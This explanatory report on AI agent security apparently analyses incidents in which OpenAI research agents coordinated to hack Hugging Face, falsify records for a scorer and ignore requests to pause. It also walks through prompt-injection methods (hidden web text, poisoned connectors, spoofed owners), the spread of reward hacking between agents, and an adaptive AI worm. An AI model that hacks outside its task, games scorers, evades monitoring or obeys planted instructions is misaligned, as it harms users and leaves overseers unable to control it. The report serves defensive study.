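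Joshua Saxe, who started the team at Meta that tests models' hacking abilities, told ChinaTalk that basic, well-known precautions would have stopped the Hugging Face incident. Saxe said that OpenAI's sandboxes were too weak and that nobody seemed to be watching the agents, even though human monitoring was standard practice. Saxe blamed time pressure and a culture like a graduate student lab's. Anthropic, Meta, Irregular and the UK's AISI have had similar incidents, according to Saxe.

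The record supports much of this. The agents shared a login that they did not need to share, and staff had three chances to stop them before Hugging Face was involved. On 19 July the agents got deeper into OpenAI's network through a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel, so OpenAI had a patch gap of its own. OpenAI also had a tool that monitors agents' written reasoning but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the tool's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably optimistic, because after the incident OpenAI taught the tool to recognise this kind of behaviour.

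Basic precautions would not have protected against everything, because several of the flaws in Artifactory and in Hugging Face's software were unknown, so neither company could have patched them. But OpenAI could have kept the agents away from any service connected to the internet, whether or not it had a known flaw. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from that research environment.

Jack Cable, Corridor's co-founder, similarly told Sabin that the attacks on public websites were "quite limited, quite rudimentary" and that defenders have known how to prevent most of them for decades. His assessment applies to the website cases, not to Hugging Face, where the agents found new flaws and combined them. Cable also found it quite concerning that the probing happened at all.

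Cotra draws the more worrying conclusion that the same incident was a large step towards agents that could take control of an AI company from within. Before the investigation, Cotra had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately and gone looking for answers. In typical cases of reward hacking published six months earlier, a single agent edited a test so that it would pass, or opened an answer file it was not supposed to see. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents with different tasks worked for days on ways to cheat that would help all of them. Some risked failing their own task so that the others could learn something.

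The jump may have been smaller than it looks. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, partly while the accidental message board was in use. The model may have learned to look for such boards because it had been rewarded for using one. A model without this history might not do the same, although agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The group was also often clumsy. Agents duplicated each other's work and ignored requests to pause, and their campaign was based on a mistake about the scorer. They aimed their attempts to falsify records at the automatic scorer, and they described the plan quite openly in their written reasoning.

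This openness is only partly reassuring, because the investigation depended on it. The investigators would have had a much harder job if the agents had been trying to deceive people and had kept their plans out of their written reasoning. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

Saxe and Cotra disagree less than they seem to. Saxe addresses whether known precautions would have contained this summer's models, and expects that what works today will not be enough in a year. Realistic training also makes containment harder, because it needs thousands of agents working at once with realistic access to software. Cotra addresses how quickly the agents' behaviour is changing. If both are right, AI companies can prevent another incident like this one with methods they already have, but will need better ones soon. Even with existing methods,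 they have not found prevention easy. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) describes evidence that OpenAI's agents may have attacked a cryptocurrency exchange in September, two months after the company had begun tightening its controls.

Better sandboxes also do little to contain customers' agents that need internet access for their work, so something else has to keep those agents from attacking the websites they visit.

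### What the tests show about agents in ordinary use

The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked under conditions very different from ordinary use. OpenAI had turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests to measure what the models could do at their best. The agents also lacked the standing instructions that customers' agents receive and the second model that reviews risky actions. Their hacking tasks were sometimes impossible, and they had a lot of time to work on them.

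The test therefore shows that the models could carry out such an attack and would sometimes do so unasked, but not how often a customer's agent would. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI also ran its reviewing model on some of the July transcripts, and that model flagged most of the dangerous actions.

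These results are encouraging but preliminary, and they come from the company that sells the product. They also show that much depends on the protections around the model. A business that builds its own agent may write weaker instructions and skip the reviewing model to save money, and someone who runs an open-weight model can leave out all of them.

A reliable base rate for these attacks would resolve much of the uncertainty, but the available figures are hard to use. If "tens of thousands" of agents means between 20,000 and 90,000, the 700 attackers were roughly 1 to 4% of the agents OpenAI launched. But over 90% of the agents active on the message board during the attack took part. An agent's chance of joining therefore depended mostly on whether it had found the others, and neither percentage is a good estimate of the risk from an agent working alone on a spreadsheet.

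The website cases don't show how often agents attack, either. Thirteen of the 899 requests were attacks, or about 1.4%, but a single agent might have sent all 13. The researchers could see only the agents that had used a few public services. Sabin reports that AI companies and researchers are examining tens of thousands of cases in which models went beyond the limits of their tests, but we can't calculate a rate without the total number of runs. Ten thousand cases would be 1% of a million runs but 0.001% of a billion.

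OpenAI's review is unlikely to fill this gap for customers' agents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described it as covering agents' internet access "during training and evaluation" in Associated Press' *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026). Many businesses hold the records of customers' agents, and they may not look for such behaviour and have little reason to publish it if they find it. The small number of known cases among deployed agents is therefore only weak evidence that such cases are rare.

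Many customers will give an agent a task it can't complete because a link is dead, a login has expired or a website blocks automated visitors. In this respect, ordinary use is closer to testing than it seems, even though few customers will assign an impossible hacking task. The first agent to probe Artifactory, on 8 May, was filling in a spreadsheet and could not open the files.

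## Agents taken over through what they read and install

Even if an agent's model never attacks anything unless told to, its owner can still lose a mailbox, because the instructions may come from a stranger. The stranger can plant them in text the agent reads, and may not need a software flaw or a stolen password.

### Why a model follows a stranger's text

The program that runs an agent sends the model one long sequence of text containing the developer's standing instructions, the owner's request, and the web pages, emails and files that the agent has opened. Markers show where each part came from, and developers train models to obey the owner and treat what the agent opens as information. But this is only a learned tendency, and nothing in the model's design prevents it from following a command in a web page, email or file.

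Databases used to have a similar problem. A visitor could type a command into a website's search box, and the database would run it. Programmers largely solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. Language models have no equally firm separation between commands and other text, and adding one is hard because an agent is useful only if what it reads can change what it does. If an email says a meeting has moved to four o'clock, the agent should update the calendar. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) concludes that instructions to the model can't provide enough security by themselves and that developers need checks outside the model.

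Suppose a librarian asks an agent to compare three suppliers' printer paper and order ten boxes of the cheapest. One supplier has hidden a sentence on its web page, in white text on a white background, saying that library purchasing rules require the premium paper. The agent receives the page as plain text, so the hidden sentence appears in the same sequence as the librarian's request. The model may take it for a real rule and write an order for premium paper, which the program places because the librarian has allowed the agent to buy things. The agent truthfully reports that it has ordered ten boxes of paper, but the librarian doesn't learn the price until the invoice arrives.

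The same steps can do much more damage if the agent can access a mailbox. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an agent that, while summarising an inbox, reads an email containing hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages. An attacker can send that email to a thousand people without knowing which of them use an agent.

Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for this kind of attack. The security company Check Point detected about five times as many planted instructions in May 2026 as in March, and they made up nearly 1% of the prompts it observed, according to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026). The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud, an established company,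 had also been sending prompts that asked AI agents for local data and their operating instructions. The company described this as a measure against abuse and said it would stop.

Planted text can also take effect long after an agent reads it. Many agents save notes for later sessions, and *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers can poison this memory. The planted instruction can then remain in the agent's notes after the owner closes the web page and starts a new task.

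### Connectors, packages and old flaws

Agents reach other services through connectors, small programs that let a model do things such as read a mailbox or send a message. Many connectors follow a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Each connector comes with a written description of what it does. The model reads this description, so the description can hijack an agent just as a web page can.

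SmarterArticles describes an April 2025 demonstration in which the security company Invariant Labs built a connector that offered a random fact of the day. The connector later changed its description to include instructions for using a legitimate WhatsApp connector. The agent then sent the user's message history to a stranger's phone number. Permission prompts did not prevent this because the user had already approved the WhatsApp connector.

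Ordinary software flaws are also more dangerous in an agent than in most other programs, because an agent can run code and may hold the passwords to the mailbox, the shared files and the supplier accounts. A flaw in a program that only displays the library's opening hours exposes little else if the owner has isolated it properly. But if an agent installs a package that contains a flaw or malicious code, an attacker may get everything the agent can reach. Coding agents install packages all the time, often without anyone checking them first.

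Hijacking can also expose old flaws that outsiders could not reach before. Suppose the library's payroll program has a flaw that only a logged-in employee can trigger. The library might reasonably leave it unpatched for months, since it trusts its employees. But if the librarian's agent is logged in to the payroll program and also reads email from strangers, anyone who can email the agent has a chance of triggering it.

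### IBM's tests of two commercial products

In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research attacked two commercial agent products, with permission, to test whether such products are safer than hobby projects. They might be, because companies review their code before release.

One product was an assistant for software developers on GitHub. When somebody reported a bug, a developer could tag the report to have the assistant read it, search the project's code for the cause, and suggest a fix. The testers worked on an isolated copy of the product. Access to the product's code sped up their work, but they think a determined attacker could have managed without it.

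An attacker needed only permission to post a bug report. When the report contradicted the code, the assistant often relied on the report, so a made-up error message could influence the fix the assistant suggested. Attackers could also use formatting to hide instructions from human readers while leaving them visible to the assistant. When an attack failed, the assistant gave detailed feedback, which would have let attackers practise on their own projects first.

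The developers had limited the assistant to a list of approved commands, but some of those commands could run others that were not on the list. The testers used this to take control of the container, the closed environment in which the assistant ran. The container was badly isolated and could reach cloud storage that held copies of other customers' code. Monitoring did not flag the activity because it came from one of the company's own trusted services.

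When the testers asked about safeguards, the product's developers replied that users who tag a bug report "are consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent", but that consent isn't meaningful if the report contains instructions the users can't see.

The other product let customers build their own agents, which could run code on the company's servers. The model identified one piece of code as potentially unsafe but ran it anyway. Customers could also run code through a debugging page that bypassed the model. Files sometimes remained from one session to the next, so one customer might have seen another's data.

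Two products are too few to show how common such problems are, and both companies may have fixed them since. But much of the damage in these tests came from ordinary mistakes. A more robust model might have ignored the instructions planted in the bug report, but it could not have repaired the container or closed the debugging page.

### OpenClaw and Moltbook

OpenClaw is a free, open-source assistant that people run on their own computers. It connects a model of the owner's choice to messaging apps such as WhatsApp and iMessage, and it can use a browser, open files and run commands. Eykholt and colleagues reviewed its code as of February 2026 and found more protection than its reputation might suggest, including sandboxes for some tools and lists of people allowed to contact the agent.

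The main session, however, ran outside any sandbox by default and usually had the same powers as the owner's account. The settings were so complicated that owners could easily weaken the protection by accident. One flaw, CVE-2026-25253, let an attacker run code on the owner's machine after a single click. Eykholt and colleagues discovered another flaw that could make the assistant stop working.

Developers can patch such flaws, but the reviewers were more worried about a danger in OpenClaw's design. OpenClaw can change its own code and settings, so a hijacked agent could switch off its own protections. Eykholt and colleagues say this danger is inherent in letting the agent act as its owner. Their review doesn't estimate how many installations are exposed to the internet, so readers can't tell from it how many people are at risk.

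Many OpenClaw agents can also post on Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents. *Agents of Chaos* reports that 2.6 million agents were registered in its first weeks, though one person can register many agents and some may never do anything. Every post on such a site is text from a stranger, and one planted instruction could reach many agents.

### Two weeks of live attacks

*Agents of Chaos* tested OpenClaw in conditions closer to daily use. In February 2026, the researchers set up six agents, four running on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine. The agents used email and the chat service Discord, and they could run any command and change their own instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make them misbehave.

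Many of the successful attacks were polite requests. The agents did most of what strangers asked unless it looked obviously harmful. One researcher pretended to be in a hurry and got a list of 124 emails, then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another agent refused to give out a social security number from an email. When the researcher asked for the whole email, the agent sent it, including the number, a bank account and medical details.

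The agents were also bad at checking who was speaking. A researcher changed his Discord name to the name of an agent's owner. The agent noticed this in the channel where they had been talking, because his account number was still the same. In a new private channel, it accepted him as the owner, deleted its own memory files and gave him administrative access.

The most elaborate attack used a document that an agent trusted. A researcher persuaded the agent to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and to save a link to the document in its memory. The document was on an outside website where the researcher could still edit it, and he later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in certain ways. The agent obeyed, trying to get other agents to shut down and removing people from the server. It also shared the document with another agent without being asked, which is one way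 hijacking can spread between agents.

More obvious attacks failed. One researcher hid commands in coded text and in a picture, and tried more than 14 variations of fake administrator messages, but the agent refused every time. These agents were apparently better at recognising text that looked like an attack than at working out whether someone had the right to make a request.

The study was designed to show that such failures can happen and did not estimate how often they do. The agents had unusually broad permissions, and the software was new and full of bugs. Both models now have stronger successors. Still, an individual who gives OpenClaw full access to a computer has a similar set-up, usually without the twenty researchers who watched for mistakes in the study.

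### How often hijacking succeeds

The largest public test is a series of competitions run by the security company Gray Swan with AI companies and British and US government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful without mentioning it in its final answer. In one scenario, the attack had to make the agent mark an urgent email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

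The participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, about 3% of the total. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were not reliably harder to hijack. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants were not running out of attacks that worked. They could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. Real attackers seldom know this much, so their success rate per attempt is probably lower.

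Gray Swan later turned the best attacks from its competitions into a fixed test. Anthropic's September card reports how often an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the test, but Anthropic chose to publish it. A fixed set of attacks also favours models whose makers have had time to prepare for similar ones.

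The results are much worse when the attacker can adapt. Gray Swan trains an automated attacker, called Shade, on the same scenarios that it later uses for the test. Anthropic's card includes results for Fable 5.1 from two versions of Shade, along with a browser test of Anthropic's own that reuses attacks developed against an older model:

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts without extra safeguards | With extra safeguards |
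|---|---|---|
| Coding, older version of Shade | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Using a computer's screen and mouse | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browsing | 2.64% | 0% |

Even with the safeguards on, the stronger version of Shade succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Anthropic considers this test far more favourable to the attacker than real life, where attackers can't train on their exact target and repeated attempts may give them away.

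Fable 5.1's filter for dangerous hacking requests passes many coding tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding results, all of the stronger attacker's successes came through the older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijack. This is a good sign for newer models, although the filter may have sent the hardest cases to the older one. The combined rate is the relevant one for customers, because they get answers from both models.

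Independent tests find higher rates, partly because they include cheaper and older models. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models and found that 19.6% of attacked runs ended in a hijack. The rate was 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 41.9% for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Even failed attacks did harm. Haiku's score for useful work fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when its material contained planted instructions.

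### What a low rate means over many attempts

Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the single-attempt figure for Fable 5.1, and the attempts are independent. The chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is then 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance is about 10% with 100 attempts and more than 99% with 5,000.

Attackers can use AI agents to automate the search for prompt injections that work. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) uses eight teams of two agents, and each agent can test up to 20 attempts, for a maximum of 320.

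Repeated prompt injection attempts are not fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed in 38% of cases after ten tries and in 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Some scenarios apparently resisted almost every attack, so assuming independence overstates the danger to a well-protected target.

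An attack success rate of 0.1% can understate the danger when many people use the same model. An attacker can try 1,000 messages on a private copy of an agent, find the one that works, and send only that one to real victims. That message could succeed far more than 0.1% of the time, because the attacker has already discarded the failures. It won't work on every victim's agent, since their instructions and tools may differ, but each victim may see only one suspicious email.

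### Better training or tighter limits

Some developers think training is close to solving the problem. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, July 2026). The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when the model ran in Anthropic's own software. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) tried two earlier methods of training automated attackers. Neither produced a single successful attack on the leading models, so the attackers had no successes to learn from.

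Others doubt that training will ever be enough. OpenAI said in December that the problem might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Mick McNeil, who runs the agent company Deliverance AI, said that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection" (Constantin, 2026, *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*). In July, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, and *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) traced all four attacks to one shared flaw.

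Past test results support the doubters. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test in February. By September, Gray Swan's stronger attacker succeeded in 91% of its coding attempts against the newer Opus 5 without extra safeguards. Opus 5's result on Gray Swan's fixed test also got worse, from 2.0% after 15 attempts in The Decoder's report to 4.8% in the September card. The test had gained 670 new attacks, so the model had not necessarily changed. An attack success rate of zero may therefore mean only that nobody has tried the right attack yet.

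*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may contain the same attack thousands of times in slightly different words. The finding therefore supports training on more varied attacks rather than abandoning training.

Some people want to limit what a hijacked agent can do. An agent that can't send messages can't forward a mailbox, whatever it reads. But Anthropic says any agent that can both read private data and act on the user's behalf is exposed, and people want agents largely because they can do both. Asking the owner to approve each action is a weak compromise, as the hidden text in IBM's test and the WhatsApp demonstration both showed.

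Anthropic combines training with outside checks. Its strongest safeguards scan what the agent reads for planted instructions and block actions that seem dangerous. With both training and checks in place, no attack in the 110 browser scenarios worked against Fable 5.1. The checks are also trained systems that can make mistakes, so they lower the odds of a hijack but do not set a firm limit on what an agent can do.

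How much an owner can rely on training depends on what the agent has access to. A small chance of error is acceptable when the agent might order the wrong printer paper, but much harder to accept when it reads strangers' emails and holds the payroll password, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. Until models can withstand attackers who adapt, such an agent needs firm limits as well as training.

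Limits matter even more for people who run small models to save money. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) planted instructions in documents that models used to write compliance records. The attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, but 83.8% to 89.7% against three small open-weight models.

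## What many copies do that one copy cannot

A large group of agents can be far more dangerous than its size suggests, because agents can pass on what they find and imitate one another, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Without these effects, a thousand agents would cause about a thousand times as much harm as one. Large groups also have some weaknesses that single agents don't.

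### Shared discoveries

Suppose 300 agents separately try to get into the same system, and each has a 1% chance of finding a way in. On average three succeed, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If the first to succeed posts its method where the others can read it, all 300 get in. Sharing the method therefore raises the average number that get in from three to about 285, without making any agent better at hacking.

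The attack on Hugging Face grew this way. Early on 11 July, an agent found a way to make the company's servers return private files. Another agent repeated the method and posted it on the message board. According to Wijk and colleagues, the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to more than 90%.

Discoveries also outlasted the agents that made them, because shutting down an agent does not remove what it has already shared. The agent that had started the board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then directed the work of hundreds of others. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running on a different research model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package service and used them to regain administrator access.

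A group can also run experiments that would be useless to a lone agent because the results come too late for it to use. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it never sees how the scorer handles that answer. Some agents on the board left behind small programs that reported on the scorer after the agents' runs ended, and one program eventually revealed part of the command that started the scorer. Another agent tried to force its environment to restart and never came back, and the others warned against repeating the test.

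Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group of agents reached several results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run. They did not test this by giving lone agents the same problems, and they admit that it is difficult to judge how hard some of these results were to reach. The group never found a general way to fool the scorer during the days they studied, and some of the cooperation may have been a distraction. Their conclusion is most convincing for the experiments that ended an agent's run.

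All of this requires agents to be willing to communicate with one another. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and thinks this training led them to cooperate even where the tool was switched off. In one of the research model's training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

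### How cheating spreads

Agents can pick up bad behaviour as well as useful methods from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the design and analysis of each in writing beforehand.

Each agent received a programming problem and tests for its code. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions prohibited bypassing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and required agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing a program that returned the wrong answer for that test's input. Agents in teams could also read a record of their teammates' code and usually see whether the system had accepted it.

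| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No work by other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

These figures come from several experiments with one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. In the first round of one experiment, 33% of agents cheated even though the team's record was still empty and they had no example to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests.

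Agents may have copied the cheats for two reasons. An accepted cheat suggests that cheating is allowed, and it also shows the agent a method that works. Honest teammates couldn't show one because correct code always failed. Permission clearly matters, since changing only the label on the same code changed how many agents copied it. But a third of agents copied the cheat even after a reviewer had almost always rejected it, so seeing a working method probably matters too.

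Results for other models varied widely. GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time when it could see one accepted cheat, compared with 9% when it couldn't, and GPT-5.6 Terra cheated 58% of the time compared with 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid points to another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so Opus 5.5's result may not hold for Anthropic's models in general.

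Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw its six neighbours' latest code without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when Vaid used a different programming problem, the cheat did not spread and all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the 44% figure depends heavily on the task.

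The study doesn't measure how often groups of agents break into computers. Cheating here meant writing a few dishonest lines in the agent's own program, with no outsider involved. An agent that does this might still refuse to attack a stranger's server, and most break-ins take more skill than copying a few lines. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks.

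The finding that applies beyond this experiment is that how an agent behaves alone can be a poor guide to how it behaves in a group. The models' weights did not change between conditions, and every agent had the same rule in its instructions. At Hugging Face, too, after seeing others take part, agents joined an attack that they had recognised as wrong, and many of them got the methods they lacked from the message board. A developer that tests its agents one at a time could miss such changes in behaviour, so Vaid recommends tests in which agents can see one another's graded work.

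### The same weakness in every copy

Imitation needs some contact between agents, but copies of one model can fail together without any. If 1,000 agents meet the same trap, such as a web page with planted instructions, and each has a 1% chance of falling for it, ten will fall for it on average.

If 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of falling for a trap, an average of ten will be hijacked. If the agents are independent, the actual number will almost always be between two and 20. If they are identical and respond in exactly the same way, there is a 99% chance that none is hijacked and a 1% chance that all 1,000 are. A security team that can deal with 20 hijacked agents a day would almost always cope with the independent agents, but it would be overwhelmed if all 1,000 identical agents were hijacked at once.

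Real agents fall somewhere in between. Let n be the number of agents, p the chance that each one fails, and ρ the correlation between any two agents' failures, from 0 for independent agents to 1 for identical ones. The variance of the number of failures is then

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how far the number of failures typically falls from its average. For 1,000 agents and a 1% failure rate, it is about 3 when ρ is 0 and about 32 when ρ is 0.1. Even a weak correlation makes days when very many agents fail much more likely.

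Attackers make this worse because they can test many traps on a private copy and use only one that works. If the copies are identical, that trap catches all of them.

Copies are rarely identical, since they have different instructions, have read different things, and choose their words partly at random. Consistent with this, trying an attack again often helped in the tests of repeated hijacking described earlier, but by less than it would have if each attempt had been independent. How strongly the failures of deployed agents are correlated is unknown and probably differs from one trap to another. Using several models should lower the correlation, though perhaps not by much if their makers trained them on similar text.

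A large group of agents can share a mistake. The Hugging Face agents falsely believed that the scorer would check their transcripts, and having more than a thousand of them did not correct the error. Some had got the idea from the same published paper, and others heard about it on the board. The agents also shared a model, so it's hard to tell how much the model and the shared information each contributed.

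Identical copies help defenders in one way, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can correct a fault in every copy at once, without waiting for millions of owners to install a patch. It can't do this for open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

### When a worm takes off

A break-in can also spread by itself, if each captured machine goes on to attack others. Researchers describe such worms with an equation borrowed from the study of disease:

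di/dt = βi(1 − i) − γi

Here i is the share of machines that are infected, from 0 to 1, and di/dt is how fast that share is changing. The infection rate, β, is the number of machines that one infected machine would infect per day if all the others were healthy. The equation includes the healthy share, 1 − i, because attacking an already infected machine adds no new infection. Owners clean infected machines at a rate γ, so a γ of 0.1 means they clean about 10% of them a day. In this version of the model, a cleaned machine can catch the worm again.

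When an outbreak begins, i is tiny and 1 − i is almost 1, so the equation is approximately di/dt = (β − γ)i. The infected share grows exponentially if β is larger than γ and shrinks if β is smaller. The ratio β/γ is the basic reproductive number, which *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* defines as the expected number of new infections a single first case causes. An outbreak can grow from a small start only if this number is above 1.

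Suppose β is 0.5 and γ is 0.1. The infected share doubles about every 1.7 days at first and eventually levels off at 1 − γ/β, or 80%. Owners could stop the outbreak by raising γ above 0.5, which means cleaning infected machines in less than two days on average. They could also prevent it by patching more than 80% of the machines in advance, because most attacks would then hit machines that can't be infected.

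A network's size gives it little protection against worms. *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* shows that when a worm scans the network at random and meets no resistance, the time it takes to spread widely grows with the logarithm of the number of machines. Making the network a thousand times larger delays the worm only by about the time it takes the number of infected machines to double ten times.

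The standard example is Slammer, a worm that used a flaw in Microsoft's database program SQL Server. *Global Spread of Infectious Diseases* reports that it infected 75,000 machines around the world in less than half an hour on 25 January 2003. Going from one machine to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings, so each doubling took less than two minutes on average. Nobody could clean machines at that pace, so the recovery rate γ was effectively zero.

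Slammer still reached only a small part of the internet, because it could infect only machines with that one flaw. The healthy share in the equation includes only machines the worm can enter, and a fast worm soon runs out of them. Fast worms also slow themselves down, because their own traffic fills the network capacity that is often the only limit on their speed.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that every traditional worm carried a fixed set of exploits, so patching the flaws it exploited was enough to stop it. A patched machine was out of the worm's reach for good, but patches were often installed late. WannaCry, a worm that encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017 and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, used a flaw for which a patch had been available for months.

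The simple equation assumes that any machine is equally likely to infect any other. In real networks, a few machines have very many connections and many have only a few. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* argues that the standard model fails on such networks. A worm that reaches one of the well-connected machines may keep spreading even when, judging by the average, it should die out. The threshold is therefore useful for thinking about an outbreak but can't be relied on to predict one exactly.

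The same model applies to a piece of text that hijacks one agent and gets it to pass the text on to others. *AgentWorm* (2026) measured how often this worked between agents, then projected the spread if every agent were in contact with five others. The projected reproductive number was between 21 and 32 with 5% of infected agents cleaned in each round of contact, and still between about 2 and 3 with half of them cleaned.

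This calculation assumes an imagined network, and the result depends heavily on each agent having five contacts. If each agent had only one contact, the reproductive number would be roughly five times lower. Cleaning half of the infected agents each round would then bring it below 1, and the outbreak would die out. Owners who let their agents act on messages from only a few known senders would therefore make such a worm much less likely to spread, even if the model remained easy to hijack.

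### A worm that adapts to each machine

Guan and colleagues built an experimental worm to test whether AI could let worms go beyond a fixed set of exploits. Each copy used an AI agent to study a machine and devise its own way to break in. The agent ran on an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single data-centre chip. The researchers withheld important details of how the worm worked and left out features that would have helped it hide.

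In each of 15 trials, the researchers released the worm in a sealed network of 33 virtual machines and left it alone for seven days. The machines imitated a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices.

| Result after seven days | Average over 15 runs |
|---|---|
| Weaknesses correctly identified | 31.3 |
| Machines under the worm's full control | 23.1 of 33 |
| Machines running a new copy of the worm | 20.4 of 33 |
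| Generations of copies | 5.1 |

The agents succeeded in only 44% of their attempts to take control of a machine, mostly because they made mistakes in the code they wrote. But when one copy failed, another could try the same machine later and perhaps take a different approach. This is also evidence that copies of one model don't always fail together, which helps an attacker who needs only one success.

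The worm could exploit flaws published after its model's training had ended. The researchers added three machines with flaws published in April and May 2026 and gave the worm access to public information about those flaws. It took full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

Patching one flaw protected a machine from Slammer, but it would have done little to stop this adaptive worm, because the agent can use any weakness it finds. Those weaknesses include poor passwords and bad settings, for which there may be no patch. Such a worm can therefore enter a larger share of machines, and that share falls much more slowly as owners install fixes.

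The worm was also designed to run its model on the machines it captured, so no AI company could cut it off and an attacker would pay nothing for each new infection. In a separate test on captured machines with a suitable chip, it set up its model and started a new copy in 69% of 32 attempts. In the main experiments, all copies instead used a shared pool of chips that the researchers provided. Guan and colleagues say this may have made the worm appear to spread faster than it would in a real attack.

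The need for such chips may limit a real worm. They are common in cloud services and research centres, but the town library doesn't have one. A copy on the library's server would have to send its requests to a captured machine that does, and too many copies could overload the few machines able to handle them.

The test network also made it much easier for the worm to spread. Every machine had at least one planted weakness and could reach all the others, and no antivirus program or security team tried to stop the attack. The test therefore shows that a worm can adapt and copy itself through a weak network without human help, but not that it could find the vulnerable machines among many well-protected ones or survive once defenders noticed it.

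Even in these conditions, the worm needed about five days to reach half the network, because each target took hundreds of calls to the model. If the spread followed the epidemic equation, starting from one infected machine in 33 with no cleaning, that implies an infection rate β of roughly 0.7 per day. To make the outbreak shrink, defenders would have to clean infected machines within about a day and a half on average. Many companies could do that if they noticed the worm, but a school with one part-time technician might not.

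The experiment is too small to show how quickly such a worm would spread on the internet. If the number of infected machines doubled every day, as this β implies, the worm would reach Slammer's total of 75,000 in about 16 days. But early growth in the experiment was close to linear, at roughly three machines a day, and at that rate the worm would take more than 60 years to reach the same total. Growth could be closer to exponential on a larger network, where each new copy has more targets to attack. Faster models and chips would also shorten the time.

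### Crowding, noise and copies on guard

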